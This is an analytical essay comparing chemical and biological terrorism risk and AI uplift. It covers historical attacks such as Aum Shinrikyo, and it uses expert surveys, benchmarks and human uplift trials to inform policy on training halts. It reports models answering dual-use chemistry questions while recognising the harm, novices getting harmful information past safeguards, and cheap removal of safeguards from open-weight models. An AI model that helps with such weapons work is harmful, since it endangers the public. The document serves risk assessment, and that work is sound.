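The biological attack that made the most people ill in the United States killed nobody. In 1984, followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh contaminated the salad bars of ten Oregon restaurants with salmonella to keep local voters at home on election day, and 751 people fell ill. Health officials at first blamed poor hygiene among restaurant workers and learned the truth only a year later, when the group's commune collapsed. The attackers had their own medical laboratory and used a common germ that rarely kills healthy adults. The attack was well within a small group's abilities, but a severity floor of even 100 deaths would exclude it.

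In autumn 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax to American journalists and senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, who killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. A panel of the National Academy of Sciences later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from, so some doubt remains.

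If the FBI was right, the attacker already had a deadly strain, a laboratory, years of training and a legitimate reason to handle the bacteria. An AI model would have added little. The letters are therefore better evidence of the danger from insiders than of what an outsider could do. They also had a large political effect. Tin and colleagues note that thirteen years after the attacks of September 2001, the US biodefence budget was nearly eleven times as large as before.

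### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo is the only group outside government to have made a serious attempt at both chemical and biological weapons. It began in 1984 as a yoga studio in Tokyo. Its founder, Shoko Asahara, came to preach that the world was about to end, and later that his followers should hasten it. The best account of the group's weapons programmes, *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), draws on interviews with former members, some of them on death row.

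The cult was rich and well staffed by the standards of terrorist groups. Bleek, who worked on the early part of Danzig's research, writes in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that it had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995, two dozen properties and several foreign offices. Members who became monks and nuns gave it everything they owned. Seiichi Endo, who ran the biological programme, had done graduate research in virology at Kyoto University. Tomomasa Nakagawa was a doctor, and Masami Tsuchiya, the sarin chemist, had a master's degree.

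The cult's violence escalated gradually. In 1988, its leaders secretly burned the body of a follower who had drowned during training. They then killed the follower's friend, who wanted to leave, and in November 1989 they murdered a lawyer who represented members' families, along with his wife and one-year-old son. In 1990 the cult spent about $7 million running candidates for parliament. Asahara won 1,783 votes out of about 500,000 and concluded that ordinary people were not worth saving.

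He asked his followers for the most powerful poison there was, then ordered them to make botulinum toxin. They collected soil in which the bacterium might live and produced perhaps 450 tonnes of yellow liquid. It seems to have been harmless. One member fell into a tank of it and nearly drowned, but did not get sick. In 1990 the cult sprayed the liquid from trucks around two US naval bases, Narita airport, the parliament and the Imperial Palace, and nobody noticed.

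The programme stopped when police arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The police knew nothing about the weapons, but the cult expected a raid and took its equipment apart. The programme restarted in 1992, this time with anthrax. Endo's team apparently had only a vaccine strain, which does not cause the disease in people, and hoped to make it deadly by genetic engineering. In 1993 they sprayed tonnes of it from the roof of a building in a Tokyo neighbourhood, with a pump that one member said "spouted like a whale". Nobody is known to have fallen ill, but the neighbours complained about the smell. Police took samples but did not have them tested until after the subway attack two years later.

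Asahara also led a party of cult doctors and nurses to Zaire, apparently to find Ebola. There is no good evidence that they brought any back. The trip may be the closest a terrorist group has come to obtaining a dangerous contagious agent.

The chemical programme did better. Tsuchiya's laboratory made sarin, and in June 1994 the cult released some at night in Matsumoto, where judges were about to rule on a land dispute involving the group. Seven people died and about 500 were hurt. The cult was also building a factory meant to produce thousands of kilograms a year, close to military quantities. Danzig and colleagues wrote in their first edition that the factory had produced a little sarin, but concluded in the second that all the sarin came from laboratory work. Nakagawa, who saw the programme up close, told them that mass production was only a few years away, but nobody can test his claim.

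In March 1995, Asahara learned that police were about to raid the cult. The World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline* records that he ordered a new batch of sarin on 18 March, probably to cause chaos and prevent the raid. Two days later, members released it on the Tokyo subway during the morning rush hour. Thirteen people died and about 6,000 went to hospital, many of them frightened rather than poisoned. Police raided the cult's buildings on 22 March. With more time, the cult might have made purer sarin and killed many more people. It had also been lucky earlier, and might otherwise never have made any sarin.

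### Why one programme worked and the other failed

Danzig and colleagues conclude that chemical weapons are probably easier than biological ones for a terrorist group that wants to kill many people. At the study's launch, Danzig attributed the difference to growing bacteria taking "a hands-on feel", whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe (Global Security Newswire, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). Specialists call this feel tacit knowledge, a skill learned by practice that is hard to write down. Endo was trained in viruses and had little of it for bacteria. The equipment and materials for sarin were also sold openly at the time.

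Lack of skill was only one of several causes of the failure, though, and any of the others might have been enough on its own. The cult probably never had a dangerous strain of either bacterium. Other microbes contaminated the botulinum tanks, the sprayers clogged or poured out liquid instead of spraying it, and members misjudged the wind. Bleek argues that if the cult had solved one of these problems, the next would probably have stopped it. *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* also concludes from the failure that getting a virulent strain and spreading it are much harder than many people had claimed.

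The cult's organisation also hindered the work. To keep it secret, a small circle of leaders did most of it, which cut them off from more skilled people. They also exaggerated their progress to please Asahara, who gave money and authority to people who couldn't judge the science. Even half-hearted police attention made them shelve the work several times. Asahara himself blamed the failure on the Americans, who he said had exaggerated the danger of biological weapons to trick groups like his into wasting their time.

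Danzig and colleagues warn against finding this record reassuring, because the cult kept going through years of accidents and failures until something worked. Bleek adds that the cult's failures owed as much to its own bungling as to the difficulty of the task, and a later group may make fewer mistakes.

### Are chemical attacks the likelier threat because they are more common?

Attackers outside government have chosen chemicals about eight times as often as biological agents, and the one group that seriously tried both succeeded only with a chemical. Going by past frequency, a city would be right to train its ambulance crews for chlorine and cyanide first.

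Past frequency is a poor guide to the risk of the rare event that causes most of the damage. If there is a fixed chance p each year that somebody deliberately starts a pandemic, the chance of 35 years without one is (1 − p)^35. That is 70% if p is 1%, and about 5% if p is 8%. The absence of a deliberate pandemic since 1990 therefore makes an annual risk much above 8% unlikely, but it is little help in telling a risk of 1% from one of 0.01%.

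If a pandemic killed 64 million people, as in the worked example, even a 0.01% annual risk of one would mean an average of 6,400 deaths a year, compared with about 16 a year in START's record. The risk would have to fall to about one in four million a year for the two averages to be equal.

A sceptic can fairly reply that this arithmetic makes any imaginable disaster look urgent if its toll is large enough, so there must also be some reason to think the risk is real. There are some reasons here, though they are modest. Contagious diseases that kill millions exist in nature, the Soviet Union produced smallpox as a weapon, and Aum looked for Ebola. But the record contains almost no attempts to attack people with such diseases. Apart from unidentified agents, the most common biological agents that Tin and colleagues list are ricin, anthrax, botulinum toxin, sewage and HIV. HIV is the only named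 germ on that list that normally passes from person to person, and it does not spread through casual contact.

So the frequency argument supports preparing better for chemical attacks, because they will probably keep killing small numbers of people. It gives little support to halting AI training over them.

### Does the old record still count if AI lowers the barriers?

People who worry about AI often dismiss the record altogether, arguing that attackers failed because the work was hard and that AI will make it easier. The example they cite most is Aum. In September 2026, The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* reported that several people working on biological risks had pointed to the cult, fearing that AI tools could help such groups carry out similar attacks. They were referring to Aum's chemical attack, which succeeded without AI.

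Their argument is stronger when applied to Aum's biological programme. The cult had money, buildings, determination and years in which the police largely ignored it, but it lacked skill and scientific judgement. An AI adviser that could tell Endo why his cultures were failing, and tell Asahara that Endo was exaggerating, might have removed two of the obstacles. If so, the failures of groups without such an adviser would be a poor guide to what groups with one could do.

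The same reasoning applies less to the cruder, more common kinds of chemical attack. The twelve criminals who killed 203 people evidently did not need an expert, and a chatbot would have told them little of use. Where knowledge was never the main obstacle, the past record should still be a fairly good guide, and a better one than it is for biological attacks. For nerve agents, its reliability falls somewhere in between and depends on whether AI can help someone get around the controls on precursors, as Jogalekar fears, or can only explain chemistry that a graduate could learn anyway.

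Forecasts that this pattern will change have a poor record. After Aum and the anthrax letters, several public figures and political scientists predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with one of these weapons within five or ten years (*A review of the question of WMD terrorism*, 2019). No such attack has happened, although the internet has since made a great deal of technical information available to everyone.

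Part of the explanation is that few attackers want these weapons enough to persist. Plotters are known to have abandoned 32 plots in START's database, and at least 12 of those led to a plot with conventional weapons instead. AI may not change that preference for conventional weapons. University of Cambridge researchers found in July 2026 that Boko Haram, the Nigerian militant group, had used several AI chatbots for military work, including designing explosive devices. But the preference could depend on how hard the alternatives look. In Sydney in 2017, an Islamic State cell dropped a chemical plan in favour of bombing an aircraft, then returned to the chemical plan when the bomb plot failed, until police stepped in.

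## At which steps could AI help each kind of attacker?

AI could make some steps of a chemical or biological attack much easier while leaving others as hard as before. In *Revolution or Evolution?*, a study for the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, Bajema and Zarka (2025) divide the work into five stages: research, acquisition of materials and equipment, production, weaponisation (turning the agent into a usable weapon) and delivery. They expect AI to help biological work most in early design, and chemical work most in acquisition and in planning how to make the agent. They call the chemical gains "incremental".

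### How the Vienna study was done

Over a year, Bajema and Zarka reviewed the literature, interviewed specialists, ran a survey and held a workshop on the next five to ten years. The survey had about 150 questions on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and respondents answered only those in their own field. Most of the main questions on biological weapons drew between 29 and 53 answers, and those on chemical weapons between 17 and 34. Most respondents came from the United States and its allies.

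The findings are therefore expert opinion, and those on chemical weapons come from a small group. The researchers chose this method because they had hardly any real cases of AI use in weapons programmes to study. They report most answers in phrases such as "a majority" or "strong consensus", so it is hard to tell how many respondents disagreed.

The US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the part of the Pentagon that works against weapons of mass destruction, paid for the study. The agency has no obvious reason to want the threat played down, so the funding probably doesn't explain the modest conclusions. The study's age is a bigger problem, because AI models have improved a great deal since it came out in September 2025.

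### Why help at one stage may change little

An attacker has to get through all five stages. If success at one stage does not depend on success at another, the chance that the whole project works is the product of the five separate chances:

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

AI's effect on an attacker's chance of success depends on whether it helps at the stage where the attacker is weakest. Suppose, using invented figures, that a trained chemist has a 90% chance of getting through research, 20% for acquisition and 50% for each of the other three stages. The chance of completing all five is then about 2.3%. A perfect AI tutor that raised the research figure to 100% would raise the overall chance only to 2.5%, while a tool that raised the acquisition figure from 20% to 40% would double it to 4.5%.

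"Incremental" gains can still matter because the chances at each stage multiply. If AI raised each of the last four chances in the same calculation by a fifth, so that 20% became 24% and 50% became 60%, the overall chance would roughly double to 4.7%.

The formula leaves out how many people attempt an attack and how many die if it succeeds. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), which covers how smaller wars might affect terrorism, separates expected harm into the rate of attempts, their success rate and the severity of attacks. It predicts an overall increase but describes its size as very uncertain, particularly for biological attacks.

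### Research and the 40,000 molecules

In biology, AI can search the scientific literature, propose new proteins or toxins, and predict how a change to a virus might affect it. The specialists in the Vienna study thought AI would help biological work most with these tasks. They also warned that biology is "messy" and that a computer design may not work in a living organism.

Chemistry software can suggest new compounds and predict how poisonous they would be. The best-known demonstration is the 2022 drug-discovery experiment by Fabio Urbina and colleagues, described earlier. Their company's software for designing medicines normally marked down molecules that looked toxic, but for the experiment the researchers made it favour them. In under six hours it produced about 40,000 candidates that met their threshold. Some were known nerve agents that had not been in the training data, so the predictions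 were not all worthless.

The researchers made none of the molecules, so the experiment can't show how many would be as poisonous as predicted, how many a chemist could make, or how many would stay stable long enough to use. Jogalekar is sure that more than a few would match or exceed the known nerve agent on which the search was based. That is plausible with so many candidates, but nobody has tested it.

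The experiment is also weak evidence of what novices could do, since the people who ran it were specialists using their own company's software. It is better evidence that AI could help experts, but it is unclear how much a weapons programme would gain, because states already have nerve agents that kill in tiny amounts. Bajema and Zarka expect AI to improve on known classes of chemical agent more than to invent new ones. They think toxins are the most promising area for new designs. The chemical and biological weapons treaties both cover toxins, so if the trigger had separate rules for the two kinds of weapon, its drafters would have to decide which rule applies to toxins.

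The software was a specialised tool, much smaller than the general-purpose models that proposals for a halt usually target, so a halt on training more capable chatbots would not have prevented the experiment. A halt would have more effect if the danger came from general models that can run such tools for people who don't know how to use them. Jogalekar thinks general models are already starting to do this.

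### Acquisition and the lists of controlled chemicals

The case for worrying about AI help with chemical weapons is strongest at this stage. Governments monitor trade in the most important precursors, the chemicals used to make nerve agents. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans these weapons, lists chemicals that states must declare and let inspectors check. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees the treaty.

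Jogalekar argues that AI weakens this system because the lists name particular chemicals and families of chemicals, and the treaty's members add to them slowly, by agreement. They added Novichok 27 months after its first use. Software can search millions of substances for unlisted ones that would serve the same purpose as those on the lists. Jogalekar also argues that knowledge and materials are not so separate, since a control on materials works only if the authorities know which materials to control. This is a reply to the common view that the real obstacle to these weapons is getting hold of materials, which AI can't supply.

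The Chemical Weapons Convention bans any toxic chemical that somebody makes or keeps as a weapon, even if the chemical isn't on its lists. But customs officers and suppliers would be less likely to notice someone assembling the materials for an unlisted nerve agent than for a listed one.

Bajema and Zarka agree that AI could help people evade export controls. They don't discuss Jogalekar, but their study contains the natural reply to him. Large quantities of precursors are still hard to get, and working with them risks an accident or discovery. Turning the product into a weapon still takes expert chemists and suitable facilities. Several of their specialists also complained that analysts assume attackers are unusually inventive, when most prefer methods they know will work. An attacker who follows a new method proposed by software is doing original research and may have nobody to ask when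 it fails.

Controls can also slow a programme without stopping it. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, points out that export controls force secret programmes to buy from many different sources. The parts may not suit each other, which forces the programme to do more research and exposes gaps in its knowledge. She is writing about biological weapons, but a secret chemical programme would face much the same problem.

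Jogalekar thinks AI makes a nerve-agent attack "marginally but consequentially more probable", and accepts that it may not lead to basement laboratories and mass casualties. His estimate of how much AI helps is therefore close to the Vienna study's. He differs mainly in thinking that even a few more successful attacks could do serious political damage, for example by giving a shaky government an excuse to suspend civil liberties. A halt trigger based on the number of deaths would not count that harm.

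Jogalekar also asks for much less than a halt. He wants the authorities to judge chemicals by what they do to the body, and to use AI to find dangerous substances before attackers do. The OPCW has begun to move in this direction. Its reports in 2023 and 2025 discussed how software can predict the toxicity of molecules that nobody has made, and in 2025 it began working with four academic institutions on predicting new agents. Jogalekar complains that the 2025 report mentions large language models, the technology behind chatbots, only once. He suggests giving the OPCW early access to unrestricted versions of new models.

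For biological weapons, acquisition means getting a dangerous strain or making one. AI could tell a beginner what equipment to look for, but access to dangerous pathogens is tightly controlled, and companies that make DNA to order have procedures for screening requests. The specialists in the Vienna study saw small laboratory machines that make DNA as a growing risk, though many noted that making DNA is only one of many steps.

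### Production and the dispute over hands-on skill

How much AI can help with production depends largely on whether it can replace practical experience, which is disputed. The answer matters more for biological weapons than for chemical ones, because living things are less predictable than chemicals. Aum Shinrikyo's biologists failed to produce a working weapon, although its chemists succeeded.

RAND's *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (2026) says that the barriers to engineering a pandemic have already fallen. It describes how Rocco Casagrande, a former UN weapons inspector, brought a box of test tubes to a meeting with American officials in 2023. The tubes held ingredients that could cause a deadly pandemic if assembled properly, and he said a chatbot had given him the recipe. The demonstration was effective, but sceptics think a chatbot can't teach someone to assemble the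 ingredients properly.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, one of those sceptics, uses as her main example a Soviet anthrax factory at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan. The factory received detailed instructions and samples from the institute in Russia that had designed the weapon, but still could not make it, so scientists from the institute had to come and work alongside the staff. Adapting the process to local equipment and conditions then took three of the five years the whole effort required. She argues that some skills belong to a single person, who may not be aware of them, and that others exist only in a team that has worked together.

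People usually reply that AI can now do some of what the visiting scientists did. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* cites a warning from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that AI's help in correcting failed experiments could let groups acquire biological agents sooner. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley answers that a beginner can't tell whether the correction is right. The beginner may also lack the skill to carry out written instructions, even correct ones.

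Her example is strong evidence about factories but weaker evidence about a small group with a contagious agent, because the group would not need to produce tonnes of it. The group would still need to obtain or create the agent and keep it alive, and her argument about practical skill applies to those steps too.

The Vienna study is somewhat inconsistent about biological production. Its survey respondents saw AI and automation as a major help in scaling up, especially for well-funded programmes, but its summary of trends says the effect is limited. Both may be true if automation mainly helps states with modern equipment.

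Trained chemists can make better use of written advice, but they need it less. According to Bajema and Zarka, automated production is less advanced in chemistry than in biology because the reactions can be complicated and the safety requirements are strict. Even if AI makes a process more efficient, the person running it can still be poisoned.

### Weaponisation and delivery

AI seems to help least with weaponisation. AI models learn from data, and the Vienna study notes that little data exists on turning a germ into a weapon, because the work has few peaceful uses. Keeping a biological agent alive until it reaches its victims is still a practical problem. AI could help design devices for chemical weapons, but getting the right purity and stability takes experience and repeated trials.

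Delivery is different because much of it is ordinary planning. AI can analyse weather, crowds and routes for either weapon, though the specialists thought that help with the equipment would matter more in a chemical attack. A better plan might make a chemical attack deadlier, but the plan would matter less for a contagious agent once the disease was spreading.

The specialists agreed most strongly that AI would spread false information during an attack, which could cause panic and hinder the emergency response. They thought this could increase casualties from a biological attack, and the study suggests that a faked or falsely blamed chemical attack might have more impact than a real one. A halt trigger based only on whether a model can help build a weapon would miss this risk.

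### Is chemical information easier to get?

According to Bajema and Zarka, chemical data are more accessible than biological data, which private companies increasingly keep to themselves. If so, AI models should be rather good at chemistry, but an attacker could also find more of the data without AI. Bajema and Zarka also think requests about chemistry are harder for AI safeguards to screen than requests about biology.

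Uplift is the difference between what an attacker could do with a model and without it. Suppose a student with a search engine would score 70 out of 100 for a chemical plan and 40 for a biological one, and a new model raises both scores to 80. The uplift is 10 points for chemistry and 40 for biology, but a trigger based only on the final score would treat them as equal.

But public information can be hard to use, because it may be scattered over old papers, full of jargon or wrong. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* argues that the danger comes from AI making it easier to plan, bring together technical literature and correct mistakes. On this view, a model could help an attacker a great deal without revealing anything secret.

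Some evidence for this comes from conventional weapons. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, a researcher describes interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram. They had used AI to work out how to operate captured weapons, make bombs more lethal and study attacks that had failed. A former commander said, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy." Much of what they wanted to know was presumably available elsewhere, but they still found it worth asking AI.

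Boko Haram's case is only partly comparable to chemical weapons. The group already had weapons, and its fighters could see at once whether the advice worked. A lone student making a poison would find it harder to check an answer, and a mistake could be fatal. The argument that chemical information is already public is therefore more convincing for trained chemists and well-known agents than for beginners, who may need someone to explain what experts can already read. However, beginners are also the least able to spot the model's errors.

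### Which attackers would gain most?

The specialists in the Vienna study did not expect complete beginners to gain much. Many said that someone who needs AI to answer basic technical questions probably couldn't act on the answers. They saw more danger in people with part of the necessary training, meaning scientists who know the field but not how to make a weapon in the biological case, and people with some background in chemistry in the chemical case. The person in the invented halt clause, who has a science degree, could belong to either group.

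The specialists think states would gain the most from AI because they can train their own tools on secret data. Tests of public models would not reveal these tools. A halt agreement that covered only the largest general-purpose models would probably miss them too, so it would do little about the most capable attackers.

An AI agent (a program that carries out tasks by itself) could in theory also be the attacker. Homeland Security Newswire says there is no public evidence that one has started a biological weapons project on its own, obtained materials or released a pathogen.

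Greater capability doesn't necessarily lead to more attacks, either. Bajema and Zarka's specialists doubted that AI would change most actors' decisions about whether to seek biological weapons, because those decisions depend on what the weapon is for and what else is available. Bajema and Zarka also worry that too much focus on AI and biology may lead people to neglect chemical and nuclear risks. This is a reason to keep testing models for chemical uplift, but they don't argue that chemical uplift calls for the same response as biological uplift. Homeland Security Newswire's *History of Hype and the Possibility of a Dystopian Future* is more pessimistic about biology. It says that terrorists have so far produced only crude weapons, but that AI and synthetic biology will probably let them create pathogens that earlier groups could not.

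### What the Belfer Center expects of a first attack

In October 2026, the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, which makes nine predictions about how a first major terrorist attack with the help of AI might happen. The predictions cover cyber, biological and chemical attacks together. Stephen Casper, one of the paper's authors, explained some of the reasoning behind them in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026). The paper counts an attack as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage. This threshold is low compared with the harm a pandemic could cause, and a chemical attack could reach it fairly easily.

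Casper thinks such an attack will happen eventually, and that the risk will be credible within months or a year or two, if it isn't already. He is less certain about chemical and biological attacks than about cyberattacks, because there is less open research and no major case so far. He mentions an attack in India in which people consulted AI models about making harmful substances such as ricin. That case shows that people are interested in using AI this way, but not that the models made much difference.

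He expects the AI model used in a first major attack to be either a poorly protected one that its developer controls or an open-weight one, which anyone can download and alter. He says developers who use all the available safeguards can make their own models very secure, but removing the safeguards from an open-weight model costs at most a few thousand dollars. Open-weight models are also only about six months behind the leading models in general ability.

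A training halt would come too late for open-weight models that people have already downloaded. It could prevent later ones from becoming more dangerous, but only if it is worded correctly. The invented clause stops the parties from training anything more capable than the model that triggered the halt. A developer six months behind could therefore keep training until it caught up, then release an equally dangerous model for anyone to download. To prevent that, the agreement would have to cap training below the triggering model's capability, or forbid the release of open-weight models that reach it.

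## What have tests of AI models shown about each weapon?

Current AI models contain a great deal of information about both dangerous chemistry and dangerous biology. It is much less clear whether that information brings anybody closer to a weapon, and researchers have tested this far more often for biology. One large trial used the same method for both weapons and found that a model made no material difference to novices' attack plans for either.

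### Exams for models

The cheapest test is an exam that a model takes on its own. A widely used one, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), has 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology and 408 on chemistry. The questions leave out anything too sensitive to publish and cover related knowledge instead.

*Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives scores for four models, which ranged from 78% to 86% in biology and from 65% to 77% in chemistry. The biology questions may be easier, so the higher scores don't show that the models are more dangerous in biology.

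*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, compares the company's first open-weight model, Beam, with other open-weight models on the same chemistry questions. Accuracy ranged from 58.6% to 78.2%. Beam scored 62.4%, and guessing would score 25%. According to the report, a higher score does not by itself demonstrate an operational capability with chemical weapons. The exam doesn't test whether a model can use its knowledge in a multi-step task, or whether it would help someone who asked.

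The newsletter article *Mind the Chemical Gap* gives a human expert baseline of 43.3% for the chemistry questions, and all of these models scored higher. If outscoring experts on this exam were enough to trigger a halt, models that anyone can download would already have triggered it.

Biology has harder exams, and models beat experts on those too. One covers practical laboratory work with human pathogens, and a model gets credit only if it picks every correct statement and no wrong one. Beam scored 61%, while the typical expert scored below 31% on questions matched to their own field. All 13 models in the comparison beat the typical expert. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that writes several of these exams, tested another developer's model before release and found that the model exceeded all the expert scores on SecureBio's question-and-answer tests.

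Such results are becoming less useful as models improve. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many benchmark tasks no longer distinguish between models. Recent gains were concentrated in the difficult tasks, which are in theory relevant to real-world risk. But even a perfect exam can't measure uplift, because it doesn't show what a person could have done with only a search engine.

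### DualChem and the chemistry graduates

DualChem, a chemistry exam released in October 2026, comes closer to measuring uplift because both people and models took it. The company Scale AI developed it with the US government's centre for AI standards. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the government chose chemistry, and the developers keep the questions private so that models cannot learn them.

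*Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) describes 600 questions on subjects such as designing, making and purifying chemicals. The questions are deliberately ambiguous, so either a student or a poisoner could plausibly ask them. More than 30 models answered about 50% of them correctly on average, and the best model answered about 67% correctly.

AI raised the scores of people with a bachelor's degree in chemistry by half, from about 32% to about 48%. The invented halt clause describes a person with a science degree, who could easily be one of these graduates.

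The announcement omits the number of participants and whether those without AI could search the internet. If they had to answer from memory, a textbook might have given them some of the same gain. The graduates with AI also scored about as well as the average model alone, and well below the best models. They may not have used the best models, or they may have used them badly, in which case a more skilful user would gain more. Correctly answering a question about purifying a compound also falls far short of making a weapon.

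The models often recognised that a question could have a harmful use and answered it anyway. Sehwag told FedScoop that she would have expected them to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but they didn't. This fits the view of specialists in the Vienna study that chemistry requests are hard to screen. The models' behaviour is a reason to improve safeguards, but it doesn't show how much their answers would help an attacker.

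### A trial with both weapons

At least one controlled human trial, by Gupta and colleagues, has covered chemical weapons separately. It tested attack planning with three groups of volunteers. One group used public tools, a second used an AI model, and a third planned without the model and then revised their plans with it.

1. The organisers invited more than 7,000 people and ended up with 527 usable participants, between 120 and 140 for each kind of weapon.
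2. Each participant received a fictional attacker, an agent and a target, and had six hours to write a plan. It had to cover getting the materials, making the weapon and releasing it. The third group had four more hours to revise their plans with the model.
3. Technical experts graded each stage for accuracy, completeness and chance of success. Specialists in terrorism and policing separately graded the practical side, such as the chance that the police would step in. Each plan got between four and six blind assessments.
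4. The researchers called uplift "material" if at least one of these measures improved by a statistically significant amount and by at least 10% of its scale. The improvement had to appear both in plans written from scratch and in revised ones.
5. They then checked whether the model taught at an expert's level, whether it gave usable instructions, and whether the plans looked at least as likely to succeed as real plots had been. Their framework declares overall uplift only when a model exceeds every threshold.

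The results varied considerably by weapon. The table shows the average chance of success for plans made with the model. Where the two expert panels disagreed, the researchers used the lower average.

| | Chemical | Biological | Radiological | Nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material uplift | No | No | Yes | No |
| Model's help rated expert-level | 69% | 19% | 68% | 26% |
| Estimated chance of delivering the weapon | 11% | 7% | 23% | 8% |
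| Rate among real plots | 55% | 26% | 7% | 17% |
| Estimated chance of at least 100 casualties | 11% | 2.6% | 21% | not graded |
| Threshold based on real plots | 3% | 4% | 2% | not graded |

For the nuclear plans, delivery meant smuggling the material rather than using a weapon. After the trial, the developers added safeguards against radiological misuse, and the model no longer exceeded the thresholds when retested.

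The chemical results look more worrying than the biological ones by one measure, because experts rated the model's chemical help as expert-level more than three times as often as its biological help. But people with a search engine wrote chemical plans that were not materially worse than those written with the model, so most of the information the model provided was presumably available elsewhere. This is consistent with chemical information being easier to find than biological information. Revising a chemical plan with the model improved its practical side, though by slightly less than a material amount, and did not improve the science.

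A model can provide some uplift and still be found to provide "no material uplift", because the rule requires an increase of ten percentage points on a measure that runs from 0 to 100%. If a model raised the chance of a successful attack from 3% to 12%, the chance would be four times as high, but the rule wouldn't count the increase as material. For the biological plans, the technical experts put the average chance of 100 casualties at 2.6% with the model, so that measure couldn't have shown material uplift even if the plans written without the model had no chance. The other measures could have, so the finding is still informative, but the rule is badly suited to attacks that are very unlikely and very deadly.

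The comparison with real plots has problems too. In the database the researchers used, an agent was used in 214 of 387 chemical plots, and 11 plots caused 100 or more casualties, about 5% of those in which an agent was used. But the technical experts thought a chemical weapon was almost as likely to cause 100 casualties as to be delivered at all, so they probably overestimated how much harm a delivered weapon would do. The chemical plans beat the historical thresholds only once, by 11% to 3%, and that result may therefore mean little.

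The threshold for biological weapons is doubtful. No biological plot in the database had caused 100 casualties, so the researchers used the four attacks with ten or more and set the threshold at 4%. The chemical threshold counts only attacks with at least 100 casualties. The biological plans therefore faced a stricter test, and these two results don't show that the model is more dangerous in chemistry.

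The trial tested only plans and used just one scenario for each kind of weapon. The biological scenario involved a disease that does not normally spread between people, so the result provides little information about whether AI could help someone cause a pandemic, and that risk is the strongest reason for a halt.

In an earlier trial in 2024, Anthropic tested its Claude 3 model with 30 experts on a mixture of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tasks and found no significant uplift, according to Gupta and colleagues. They give no separate result for the chemical tasks.

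### Biological trials on paper and on computers

Researchers have run many more trials on biology than on chemistry, and the early ones found little benefit from AI. RAND asked 15 teams to plan a biological attack, some with only the internet and others with an AI model as well. It found no significant difference between the two groups' plans, but the models dated from the summer of 2023. OpenAI tested 50 experts and 50 students with GPT-4 and found at most a mild benefit.

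Later models did better. In 2025, Anthropic gave people up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. According to Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), a control group had basic internet resources, another group also had Claude with its safeguards removed, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Gupta and colleagues report that participants scored 2.53 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without it, and 1.70 times as high with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. Each group had only eight to ten members, so one or two unusually good plans could have changed these figures a lot.

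*Beam Model Technical Report* describes a small trial in which 20 people with no scientific background had five hours to plan the reconstruction of the virus that caused the 1918 influenza pandemic. Half used Beam and half used Kimi K3, a competing open-weight model. The Kimi group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group 0.4. But 17 of the 20 people scored zero, and most of the difference between the groups came from one Kimi user, who scored 56, about 85% of that group's total.

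Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift. The trial can't establish that, because it had no comparison group using only the internet. It does suggest that most people without scientific training make no progress even with a strong model. The single high score may reflect unusual ability or luck, but a pandemic would need only one successful attacker, so the average matters less here than in a medical trial.

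Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. They gave novices biological tasks that can be done on a computer, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Four of the tests also had scores from experts using the internet, and the novices with AI beat the experts on three.

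The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could give. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting information that could be used for harm, despite the models' safeguards.

This fourfold gain is larger than the gain of about half in DualChem, but the two groups were too different for the comparison to show that AI helps more with biology. The DualChem participants had chemistry degrees and already answered a third of the questions correctly, so they had less room to improve.

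### The laboratory trial

*Measuring mid-2025 LLM-assistance on novice performance in biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested whether AI helps novices with practical skills that computer tasks don't test, such as keeping cells alive or noticing that a sample has gone wrong. In a real laboratory, 153 novices attempted a series of tasks similar to the steps for making a virus, using harmless materials. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet.

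In the AI group, 5.2% of people (four of about 77) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% (five of about 77) in the internet group. AI gave no visible advantage on this main measure, which supports Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument that written instructions can't replace practical experience.

Completing the tasks was so rare that if AI had doubled the completion rate from 5% to 10%, a trial this small would probably have missed it. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks, and the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the range of uncertainty around that estimate included no benefit or a slight harm.

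The more serious limitation is that the models date from the middle of 2025, and AI has improved considerably since. A newer model might interpret a photograph of a failed experiment more reliably, or ask better questions about what the user did. It might also make no difference, if novices mostly lack steady hands and practice. Only another trial could settle this, and *Beam Model Technical Report* mentions that Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

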